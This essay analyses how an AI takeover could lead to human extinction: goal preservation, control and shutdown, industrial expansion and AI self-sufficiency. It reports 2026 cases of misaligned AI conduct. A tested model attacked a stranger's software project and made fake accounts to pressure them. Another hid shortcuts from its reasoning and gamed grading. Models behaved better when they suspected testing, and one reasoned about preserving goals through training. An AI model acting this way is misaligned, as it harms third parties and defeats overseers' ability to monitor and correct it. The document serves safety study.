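In the last row, everyone dies in the 25% of cases that end in extinction, and an average of about 35% of people die in the other 75%, for an overall average of roughly 51%.

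For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He then gives a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, because the AI is in too much of a hurry, because several AIs are racing one another, or because keeping people alive matters so little that it never gets done. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a 68% chance that people escape this danger. He raises that to about 75% because the AI might have a stronger motive or might not want rapid expansion.

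The result depends mostly on the 85%. A commenter on the post accepted the reasoning but put the chance of even slight concern at 10–15%. Replacing 85% with the midpoint of that range, 12.5%, in the same multiplication gives a 90% chance that nothing protects people from the expansion. The commenter reasonably argued that an AI trained to have a real concern for people probably wouldn't have seized power in the first place, so a takeover is itself evidence that the concern is missing or distorted. A distorted concern might be satisfied by simulated people who keep repeating that everything is wonderful. Still, many human conquerors have had some concern for the people they conquered, and it isn't obvious why an AI would need to have none.

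Greenblatt counts an extinction if it happens within 300 years of the takeover, and he counts some drastic alterations of a person's mind as death. The 25% therefore covers much slower outcomes than the scenario that alarmed people in September, which matters for any argument that uses these figures to support *fast* extinction.

### Would an AI build its own replacement?

An AI with a long-term goal seems to have a reason to keep that goal, because a later version with a different goal would work for something else. Omohundro and Bostrom both include this on their lists, and Gallow's result supports it. Southan, Ward and Semler disagree in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that means-end rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so dropping it doesn't violate this requirement.

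A commenter on *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that an AI might protect its goals because of what it values, even if rationality doesn't require it to. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, and let V_t be the AI's values at that time. An AI that maximises the expected sum of V_0(s_t) judges every future state by the values it has now, so it will resist changes to those values. An AI that maximises the expected sum of V_t(s_t) judges each state by the values it has when that state arrives, and might even welcome a new goal that was easier to satisfy. Southan and colleagues may be right that rationality doesn't favour the first kind, but the commenter argues that developers will probably build it anyway, since people are roughly like that and current AI systems seem to be a little like it too.

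If an AI does want to keep its goal, recursive self-improvement becomes risky for it, because each newly trained successor may want something else. Whether it should hold back depends on the odds. Let p be the AI's chance of getting what it wants if it stays as it is, q the chance that a more capable successor gets what the successor wants, and a the chance that the successor wants the same thing. The AI gains by building the successor if

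a × q > p.

If q is 90% and a is 20%, the left-hand side is 18%. An AI with a 30% chance of succeeding as it is should then hold back, and one with a 5% chance should go ahead.

The brake therefore works on an AI that is already in a strong position and expects to keep it. It works badly on a model whose developer will retire it in six months, because p is then close to zero and almost any successor of its own is an improvement. Competition weakens the brake in the same way, because an AI gains nothing by holding back if a rival AI will build a successor regardless. The brake doesn't apply at all to an AI that cares only about its current task, since it has no stake in its successor's goals.

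Some improvements don't require a successor either. Running the same model more efficiently, or running more copies on better chips, doesn't change its aims. The efficiency gains in the growth model are partly of this kind, though the step to superintelligence would probably need new training. Aims might also carry over to a successor without any effort. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence much more powerful ones. That influence could pass on a bad aim as easily as a good one.

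Some scenarios assume that people fail to align an AI because the problem is too hard, and that the AI then redesigns itself many times in a few months. The AI must either solve the problem its makers could not or accept the risk that its successors will have different goals. Both are possible, but a scenario should specify which it assumes, because solving the problem takes research time, and accepting the risk means that the system that ends up in control may not share the original AI's goal.

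### What models did in 2026

GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, shows a hint of goal preservation. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman (2026) found that the model occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions will shape future models. The test environments didn't mention training. When deciding what to do, the model sometimes took into account that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely later.

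A model with a bad goal could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep the goal and act on it afterwards. But in Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seems to be protecting goals it thinks its developers intended. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about how to earn reward in training. OpenAI has seen similar reasoning in its own models, sometimes so tangled that researchers couldn't tell whether a model thought it was in training. This is evidence that a model can connect its present conduct to its successors' aims, but not that its own aims stay fixed from one task to the next. Nothing in the reported reasoning involves gathering resources or getting rid of people.

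The most serious case came from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July. In a hacking exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of them, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

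Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, most of the model's answers to direct questions described the attack as harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

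Anyone trying to discover an AI's target by asking it has to account for the gap between its answers and its actions. The essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing the consequences of an action from letting that knowledge affect the choice. Mythos 5 knew the consequences, but that knowledge did not affect its choice enough. Järviniemi and colleagues think that its reasoning was biased towards finishing the assigned task, though they had no access to the details of its training and call its motives difficult to analyse. This is a small-scale version of the paper clip maker's indifference, but Mythos 5's aim was an assigned exercise with a definite end, and it had no evident use for power once it had the data.

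The replay also gives a reason to doubt that an AI would spare people because it suspected a simulation. Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to conclude that its target was simulated, and then treated this as permission to attack. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, while newer Claude models attacked far less and Opus 5.5 never tried. But the newer models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement would hold outside a test. Models seem to hold back because they think someone is judging their conduct, and an AI that had taken control would have less reason to think so.

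Training can easily change what a model writes without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Gemini 4 Argon itself didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Wanting good grades is very different from having a goal that favours human extinction. The two would be closer if a system tried to seize permanent control of whatever assigns the grades, which would take planning far beyond a single training task. The hidden shortcuts are more worrying than the attempts to game grading, because a developer looking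 for that kind of planning would start by reading the model's reasoning.

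## From greater intelligence to control of the physical world

Mythos 5 could attack a stranger's software project because its testers had given it internet access. Without that access, it could have written the same plan, but a person would have had to carry it out. A far more capable AI with a far worse aim would also need some means of acting on that aim.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that the word "intelligence" obscures this requirement. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split intelligence into capability and power, and deny that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because inventing methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt them all take time. It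 expects control to stay mostly with people and organisations, and a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly. They present this as a worldview and a median outcome, and give no probabilities. The history of earlier technologies supports their view as an account of how people hand work to machines. But slow adoption only limits the power that people choose to give an AI, and in a takeover, by definition, the AI takes power against their wishes.

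### What ability needs

Sienicki and Sienicki express a system's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c is cognitive ability, a autonomy, r resources, d the authority people have delegated to the system, k its coordination with other systems and organisations, and η the surrounding institutions and controls. Nobody can calculate anything with this, since F has no specified form. Its use is as a reminder that raising c may achieve little if the other terms stay low. Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish authority from influence. A system may be technically able to do things it has no permission to do, or it may sway a person who does have permission.

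A scenario that starts with a very capable AI therefore still has to account for:

- access, meaning some channel through which the AI affects anything outside itself, whether that is a software tool or a person who follows its advice
- resources, such as computing, money, energy and materials
- people or machines to do the physical work
- time for each stage, including the stages that thinking can't shorten
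- freedom from effective opposition, which means that people fail to notice, fail to agree on a response, or respond too late

Meeting some of these requirements makes others harder to meet. An AI that relies on more helpers gives more people a chance to notice it, and one that waits to gather resources gives its rivals time to catch up. Having many AIs doesn't remove the requirements. Holden Karnofsky has argued that human-level AIs could defeat humanity if there were enough of them, but copies need chips, permissions and coordination, and copies of one model share its weaknesses.

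Switching an AI off is the most obvious form of opposition. It works well when people know which machines are running the AI and can reach them, but less well when the activity is spread over several organisations or when hospitals and banks depend on the system. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation in the latter position can keep both the legal right and the physical means to shut a system down and still have no workable way of doing without it.

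### When a lead becomes decisive

According to Bostrom, whether the first project to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else depends on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff. If two projects follow the same path, L months apart, and capability doubles every d months, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the runner-up. With a head start of six months, that factor is 1.4 if capability doubles every year, 8 if it doubles every two months, and 64 if it doubles every month. In a slow takeoff, the runner-up reaches each stage before the leader has had much chance to exploit it.

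A 64-fold lead in ability gives an AI a decisive advantage only if it can turn that ability into power before the runner-up catches up, and if the others can't copy its methods, unite against it or retaliate. It also has to be willing to act and confident enough to risk failure. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and had the world's largest economy, yet it did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its leaders had little desire to fight another world war. An AI might be more willing to act than they were, but it would start without the army or the economy that the United States had.

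If many AI systems are about equally strong, none can take over alone, and one that tried would have to overcome the other AIs as well as people. This protects people only if some of those AIs side with them. A thousand copies of one model with the same aim count as one contender, and AIs with different aims might still find it worthwhile to work together against humans.

An AI could also become unstoppable without a single decisive lead. Scott Alexander defines a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. This could happen because the AI was able to eliminate them immediately, or because it controlled so much of government and the economy that people could no longer coordinate a change of course. In Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 25% chance that this point arrives less than three years after AI can do 90% of knowledge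 work, a 50% chance that it takes less than ten years, and a 75% chance that it takes less than fifty.

Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks it as likely as not that this stage would last more than a decade, though he calls these numbers a "hand-wavey attempt" to combine his other estimates.

### The friction objection

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) accepts that a machine could be better than the best humans at just about everything. But Kaveh thinks writers put their effort into the wrong part of extinction scenarios, writing tens of thousands of words on how such a machine comes to have the wrong goals and then two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone.

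Kaveh suspects that these writers picture the physical world as a computer that a clever enough AI could hack. According to Kaveh, they ignore how long it would take to move enough material to build a machine civilisation, and they write as if an AI could duplicate the world's supply chains overnight. They also assume that nobody would discover the preparations for a coordinated worldwide attack, which Kaveh thinks would require impossible logistics. Kaveh's main target is the ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which an AI kills everyone in 2030 once its factories and solar panels have spread far enough for people to be in the way.

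This is a serious objection to any story in which an AI goes from a data centre to world domination in a week. How serious it is for longer stories depends on how long "a long time" is. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people have thought hard about how good AIs might become but have almost never estimated how hard particular technologies are to develop. It proposes choosing one technology and estimating how long AIs would need to develop it, with explicit assumptions about how many AIs there are, how fast they work and what physical tools they have.

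Epoch AI answers the usual objection, that nobody can model a superintelligence, by arguing that a lower bound is still useful. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build something within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If the expert-level AIs probably couldn't, people would at least know that the argument depends on some ability they lack.

Alexander describes another source of delay. Technology advances partly through tinkering, and people may need to use one generation of it widely before anyone has the insights for the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no intelligence can fit a century of progress into a year. He adds that technological progress has sped up by many orders of magnitude since ancient times, so no law prevents it from speeding up again.

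Other defenders of fast takeover answer Kaveh differently, arguing that an AI wouldn't have to build a new economy to take control. The factories, ships and power stations already exist, and so do people who would willingly run them on an AI's instructions. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains why they might be willing. Automated production would be enormously profitable, and any state or country that banned the robots would miss out while its neighbours got rich. Even if the United States and China both agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from going ahead, and Binder argues that at least one would allow the robots.

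The objection and the reply concern different stages of a takeover. An AI that directed the existing economy wouldn't need a second one, so the time it takes to transport goods wouldn't determine how soon the AI could be in charge. But it would still depend on human workers, and replacing them would take a vast number of new machines, which the existing economy would have to make and transport at its own speed.

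The reply also avoids the problem of discovery only by assuming that governments and investors want the building boom, so nobody needs to hide it. In that case, people own the machines, and the scenario has to explain how control of them passes to the AI. A secret build-out would belong to the AI from the start, but it would face all of Kaveh's difficulties.

### How fast machines could multiply

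If the number of robots doubles every year, it grows a thousandfold in ten years. If it doubles every month, the same growth takes ten months. Williams (2026) notes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that predictions of this kind combine a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale. Many people who agree that machines will eventually do most physical work disagree about the doubling time by a factor of ten or more.

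Damon Binder's estimate has the clearest basis. He uses the US government's input–output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on each industry's equipment and buildings. He then calculates the fastest the economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work and everything the economy made were reinvested. Output would double roughly once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Today's economy grows far more slowly because extra factories are useless without extra workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce.

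| Estimate | Doubling time | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, everything reinvested | About a year | 10 years |
| Binder, half reinvested | 20 months | Nearly 17 years |
| Overcoming Bias | A month | 10 months |
| Forethought, the fastest case discussed | A week | 10 weeks |

The monthly figure comes from *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. It extrapolates from earlier changes in the rate of growth, starting with genomes and animal brains, and assumes that the next change will resemble the last few. A handful of cases over billions of years is thin evidence for such a precise number. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the weekly figure in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*. They expect industry to pass through three phases: AI directing human workers, then machines building more machines without people,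 and finally manufacturing with atomic precision. A scenario that uses the fastest rate has to explain how the AI reaches the technology that makes that rate possible.

Growth could start at Binder's rate and speed up. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If growth starts at one doubling a year, ten doublings would take seven and a half years at the slow end of that range and two years at the fast end.

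The fast end can't be right as it stands, because the tenth doubling would take about 17 hours. A commenter on the post points out that a solar-powered factory must collect the energy needed to build its replacement before it can double. According to Epoch AI, Binder has designed a minimal solar power system that could double in weeks, so the minimum doubling time may be short. If every doubling takes at least a month, the ten doublings take about 28 months, including 18 for the first two.

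All these figures assume an economy that is already automated. Binder also modelled the transition from today's economy, assuming that AI able to do all human cognitive work arrived now. In his model, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, and robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. He assumes no superintelligence and no new technology. A superintelligence might do better, but it would start with the same shortage of robots and machine tools.

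Tasks that machines can't do would slow the growth later than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before there were too few workers. But that is only a little over four doublings. For production to grow a thousandfold with the same workforce, machines would have to do all but one task in a thousand.

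These rates also affect who could gain a decisive advantage. Binder observes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If everyone else's output stayed constant, a country with a quarter of the world's industry would need two doublings to outproduce the rest of the world combined. A country with a tenth would need just over three, and a company with a thousandth would need ten. Governments could see the company growing and could tax, regulate or seize its factories. They would have ten years to do so at Binder's rate, or ten months if production doubled every month.

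If the others start growing at the same rate after two years, the leader keeps its fourfold gain but gets no further ahead. Hanson's extrapolation concerns the whole economy, and if everyone's output doubles every month, nobody pulls ahead. Even if one country did outgrow the rest, its government might still control it. Binder worries mainly about rulers who no longer need their citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. That would be a disaster for the citizens but not an AI takeover.

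### Robots in late 2026

Robots are still far from running an economy. Binder describes systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers, and language models that control robot arms and fly drones. On a podcast hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil predicted that in 2027 AI would be able to make robots do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. His median date for full automation of work is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the same podcast, expects superintelligence in 2027. If both are right about 2027, superintelligence will arrive when robots have only just reached roughly human speed at simple physical tasks.

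Binder thinks poor control rather than poor hardware has held robots back. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every movement. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job, including real-time control and physical prediction, could also operate a robot. That ability could spread to existing machines as quickly as a software update.

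Someone would still have to manufacture the robots. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Binder expects full-sized ones to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make as many of them as they now make cars. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At that price companies would buy robots as fast as factories could supply them, but this demand wouldn't shorten the time it takes to build the factories.

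### Defenders with AI of their own

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that the leading AI in *AI 2027* gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install "a bunch of sensors and lamps and filters" in people's buildings.

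Buterin's main example is defence against engineered disease. He guesses that better air in buildings could cut transmission fourfold, telling people at once when they are infected could cut it threefold, and modest help for the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these measures would cut transmission 18-fold, enough to stop even measles from spreading. The multiplication assumes that the measures work independently and that people adopt them nearly everywhere. Buterin admits that a war fought this way would still be extremely dangerous, but his argument doesn't require perfect defences. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

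He expects defenders to win in computer security in the long run. If only the attacker has an AI that is superb at finding flaws, the attacker wins for a while, but if software developers have similar tools, they can find the flaws before releasing the code. So a defender who gets such tools a year late may not benefit from them.

Buterin lists three preconditions for his defences to work:

1. Local authorities control physical security, and the leading AI does not control all of them.
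2. The leading AI can't disable everyone's defences at once by breaking into their computers.
3. It doesn't dominate public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare.

He thinks all three are achievable, partly by giving people their own AIs to analyse what a more persuasive AI tells them. But he concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else, so he disagrees with *AI 2027* largely about the size of the lead. He also disagrees with people who conclude that a well-meaning laboratory should win the race, because if nobody can resist the winner, nobody is protected if its AI turns out to have the wrong aims.

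In the scenario, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a deal and jointly create the system that later kills everyone, so no second-strongest AI is left working for people. This answers Buterin's point about rivals, because more AIs don't help if nobody has learned how to make any of them loyal. But the answer only works if every system strong enough to matter has the wrong aims and these systems manage to cooperate.

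A further answer is that, on Alexander's estimates, superhuman AI would probably arrive before most of the sensors, filters and secure computers had been installed. He gives an even chance that AI will go from doing 90% of knowledge work to clearly surpassing human geniuses in most fields within four years, but his median estimate for ordinary AI to spread through even half of knowledge-work jobs is ten years. He also thinks AI might become superhumanly persuasive before it is superhuman at everything else, which would undermine the third precondition first.

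Slow adoption would also hold back an attacker that needed new factories and robots. It would favour the attacker only if the existing economy and the people in it were enough for the attacker's purposes.

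## Why killing everyone is a further claim

An AI that controlled the world's governments, factories and armies could kill huge numbers of people, but to cause extinction it would have to kill everyone, which is much harder. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND points out that killing 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

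Killing nine-tenths of humanity would mean about 7.5 billion deaths, far more than in any disaster in history, and would still leave 830 million people alive. It would take ten such reductions in a row, each killing nine-tenths of those still living, to leave nobody. Each would probably be harder than the one before, because the survivors would live further apart and have had longer to adapt, though a shattered society would also have fewer ways to protect itself.

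AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* cites a participant in a large forecasting tournament who said that perhaps the most common argument there against AI extinction was "Killing humans is incredibly difficult." The tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction, which takes only about six of the ten tenfold reductions needed to kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki use a stricter definition, under which a population isn't extinct while anyone is alive, even if it is too small to reproduce.

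Dispersal protects people only if different groups face different dangers. Suppose a thousand isolated communities each have a 1% chance of surviving. If their fates are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If they all depend on the same condition, such as whether the planet stays cool enough to live on, the chance that none survives is 99%. The chance that everyone dies therefore depends heavily on whether an AI attacks people or changes the planet they live on.

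Forecasts of catastrophe need a matching correction. Sienicki and Sienicki write Q for the chance that humanity avoids extinction once a given hazardous process is under way, so that

P(hazardous process and extinction) = P(hazardous process) × (1 − Q).

Someone who gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and sets Q at 95% should put extinction by that route at 1%. Q also needs a time limit, because people might survive the first ten years and die out over the next thousand, since a small population is more vulnerable to natural disasters.

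### What RAND tested

In May 2025 Vermeer and two RAND colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They didn't ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", and they tried to prove it wrong by working through three hazards that people commonly regard as existential. Only the death of every human counted. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their results:

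- Nuclear war: they found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction.
- Engineered disease: they couldn't determine whether extinction was likely, and couldn't rule it out.
- Deliberate climate change: they judged it a true extinction threat in principle, but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

They also concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to, gained control of the relevant physical systems, persuaded or deceived people into helping it and overlooking what it was doing, and kept going without humans to maintain it. Vermeer thinks causing extinction would be "very hard", though not out of the question. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the academic literature on possible causes, similarly concludes that human extinction "cannot be ruled out".

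The study is less reassuring than its hypothesis makes it sound. One sound counterexample would refute the hypothesis, and the RAND team calls the climate case a "potential falsification". The three hazards it examines are also already known. The list of requirements is the strongest part of the study, because it gives anyone proposing a scenario four specific things to explain. But the first requirement holds only for the kinds of attack that RAND examined, since an AI could end human life without aiming to if its industry made the planet uninhabitable.

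### An AI that has already won

A month later the Existential Risk Observatory replied, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, that RAND had left out a step in which the AI first takes control. It argued that those who take power by force usually kill only enough people to make the rest give up. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which led a country of 9 million to surrender after about 1,150 deaths, or one for every 8,000 inhabitants. An AI that gained control in this way could then bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

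Rotterdam is better evidence about control than about extinction. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and most of them expected to survive the occupation. People who expected to die either way would have little reason to surrender, so an AI that planned to kill everyone would also have to hide that plan.

A commenter objected that the Observatory had unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of causing extinction. The reply was that control makes killing far easier and removes any need to hurry, because an AI with permanent control has billions of years.

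RAND's test therefore fits an AI that attacks while people can still resist, hide and recover. It fits poorly once an AI has won, because it can then return for anyone it missed. But the Observatory's AI can be thorough only because it has unlimited time, so the reply supports the claim that everyone could die without supporting the claim that they would die quickly.

AISafety.info argues that the AI might not have to look for survivors, because people in remote places could die as a side effect of its industrial growth even if they were no threat to it. This is the case in the calculation above where one condition decides everyone's fate. The argument assumes that the AI keeps expanding on Earth and doesn't care even slightly about people. Their deaths could take anywhere from months to centuries, depending on how fast its industry grows.

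Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects the takeover itself to kill more people if the AI is weaker, because a weak AI would find it harder to win without killing. But it might also spare people to keep human allies for a while. So a weak AI may have the most reason to start killing early but be the least able to kill everyone.

### Who keeps the power on

Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would look at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". AI Impacts, a research group, answers that in anything like today's economy, killing everyone would be suicide for the AI. People run the power stations and make the parts that keep them working. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the knowledge needed to make them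 is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

This self-sufficiency problem applies even to an AI that doesn't mind being destroyed. RAND includes its fourth requirement because extinction would take further action after society began to collapse. The AI would soon lose the electricity it needed to look for survivors, so it would have to reach everyone in its first attack.

AI Impacts considers several ways out:

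- The AI could assume that it will manage without people, but then it gambles its future on skills it has never tested.
- It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own power grid and making chips much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals.
- It could persuade or coerce the people who have the skills, but it would need the cooperation of all the relevant ones, and they are spread around the world.

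A commenter complained that the essay never looks at the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. One is to let people pay for the AI's practice with robots. *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Meta is testing robotic arms for maintenance in its data centres. Nobody would see such work as the start of a takeover, because the company itself ordered it.

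Another solution is salvage. If everyone died, a small group of robots could in theory use the solar panels and spare parts people had left behind to repair themselves and build more robots. Whether this would work depends on how many working replacements each robot makes, on average, before it breaks down. If the average is above one, the population grows. If it is 0.9, a thousand robots dwindle to fewer than one in 66 generations. Sceptics expect it to be below one, because robots made from scrap would be less precise than those that built them and would wear out long before they could make new chips. Optimists reply that an AI could use slower and simpler ways of making chips than companies do, because it wouldn't have to compete on price. An accident would also be much less likely to wipe out a thousand robots than one. Nobody has tested any of this, and an AI that could wait would have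 good reason not to rely on salvage.

### How many people AI still needs

Cotra has proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone to forecast, meaning the point at which AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she wrote that this might happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance that it happens within twenty years below 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

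Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, attribute much of the gap to robots. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack good enough minds, which AI progress would supply. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind. Human hands are very sensitive, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week isn't worth buying. He expects that even after a good prototype exists, it would take ten to twenty years to build the hundred million or more robots needed.

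Lee also expects machines to do 99% of many jobs, with people doing the remaining 1% at sites across the world. A mine in Chile, for example, would still need somebody in Chile. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on much of these workers' unwritten knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that a very capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error. The answer about training helps an AI that waits for companies to do it. Learning by trial and error after a sudden extinction would work only if the AI could keep its power supply running in the meantime.

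Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to count them. If the figure is 30 million, it would have to halve about every eight months for ten years to fall to a thousand. In one essential industry, demand for workers is still rising. Burleigh (2026) reports that the American energy sector will need 500,000 more workers by 2030 because of AI.

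Once an AI needs only a few thousand people, a small number of willing or coerced helpers might be enough to keep it going. Lee also thinks that an AI could in theory direct a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace them. He doubts that anyone would put up with this, and thinks it would take tens of millions of people. In either case, an AI could control the world and kill most of humanity without being self-sufficient, but it couldn't kill the people it still needed.

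### Fast, thorough and survivable

A quick extinction can serve the AI's long-term goals only if the AI survives it. The requirements to act fast, kill everyone, and survive each conflict with the other two.

| Demands in conflict | Why they conflict | Assumption that would relax the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and thorough | Reaching scattered survivors, or making the planet uninhabitable, takes time | Industry doubles in weeks, or the AI can reach everyone at once |
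| Fast and survivable | Replacing human workers takes years of building | People automate the economy before the takeover |
| Thorough and survivable | The AI may depend on the last people left | The AI waits and spares its workers until machines can do everything |

Extinction is slow if the AI waits. If people automate the economy first, the time from takeover to extinction can be short, but only because the years of building come earlier, while people still own the machines and can see what the machines are doing. Kaveh's objection about the time it takes to move material then applies to the period before the takeover.

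A scenario could instead drop the requirement that the AI survive. AI Impacts notes that some people kill others and themselves, so nobody can dismiss the possibility. But an AI without long-term goals would have much less reason to seize the world's resources, which is one of the main reasons for expecting it to kill people. Such a scenario needs an AI with a goal that gives it enough reason to kill everyone and doesn't require it to survive afterwards.

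Microscopic machines that copy themselves, a hypothetical technology, would relax all three conflicts at once. They could spread quickly, work everywhere and do without human labour, which is partly why they appear in so many accounts of sudden extinction. Many sceptics consider both superintelligence and such machines improbable, and the combination less probable still. Defenders reply that the two aren't independent, because a superintelligence might invent the machines. Cotra finds it hard to be confident that the probability of this route is very low. Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find some way to do without people, but thinks it might need an entirely different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. A scenario that relies on these machines for its speed therefore needs an estimate of how long an AI would take to invent them.

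## Published scenarios that rely on an intelligence explosion

In five well-known scenarios, an AI takes over the world after an intelligence explosion or something close to one. The scenarios were written for different purposes, which affects how much each one has to prove.

Nick Bostrom sets out a scenario in a few pages of *Superintelligence* (2014) and presents it as one sequence of events that readers can imagine. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern wrote the short story *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), hoping that it "may help stretch your imagination" about machine learning. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer says of his story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) that "It's not a prediction", but he also calls it "disturbingly plausible". The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about an AI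 called Sable. In *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to the book, they write that this story too "isn't a prediction".

Unlike the other scenarios, *AI 2027* is meant as a prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their "best guess" and write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It therefore needs the most evidence. When they published it in April 2025, 2027 was the single year they thought most likely, but their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035.

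### Where the extra ability comes from

Bostrom's sequence has four stages. First, programmers build a "seed AI" that initially needs their help to improve. In the second stage, it becomes better at designing AI than they are, and an intelligence explosion follows. The AI then prepares in secret, and finally acts in the open. Bostrom doesn't say how long any stage lasts. He discusses rates elsewhere in the book, but in the sequence he only names the explosion as the second stage.

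Gwern's story gives arithmetic for computing power instead of just naming an intelligence explosion. The AI starts as a researcher's routine experiment. Through luck it becomes unusually capable, gets onto the internet, and within a week is running on about a billion other people's devices. By then it has used about 100,000 times as much computing as the original experiment and 1,000 times as much as the largest training run people have done. The arithmetic is correct, given the story's assumptions about the devices.

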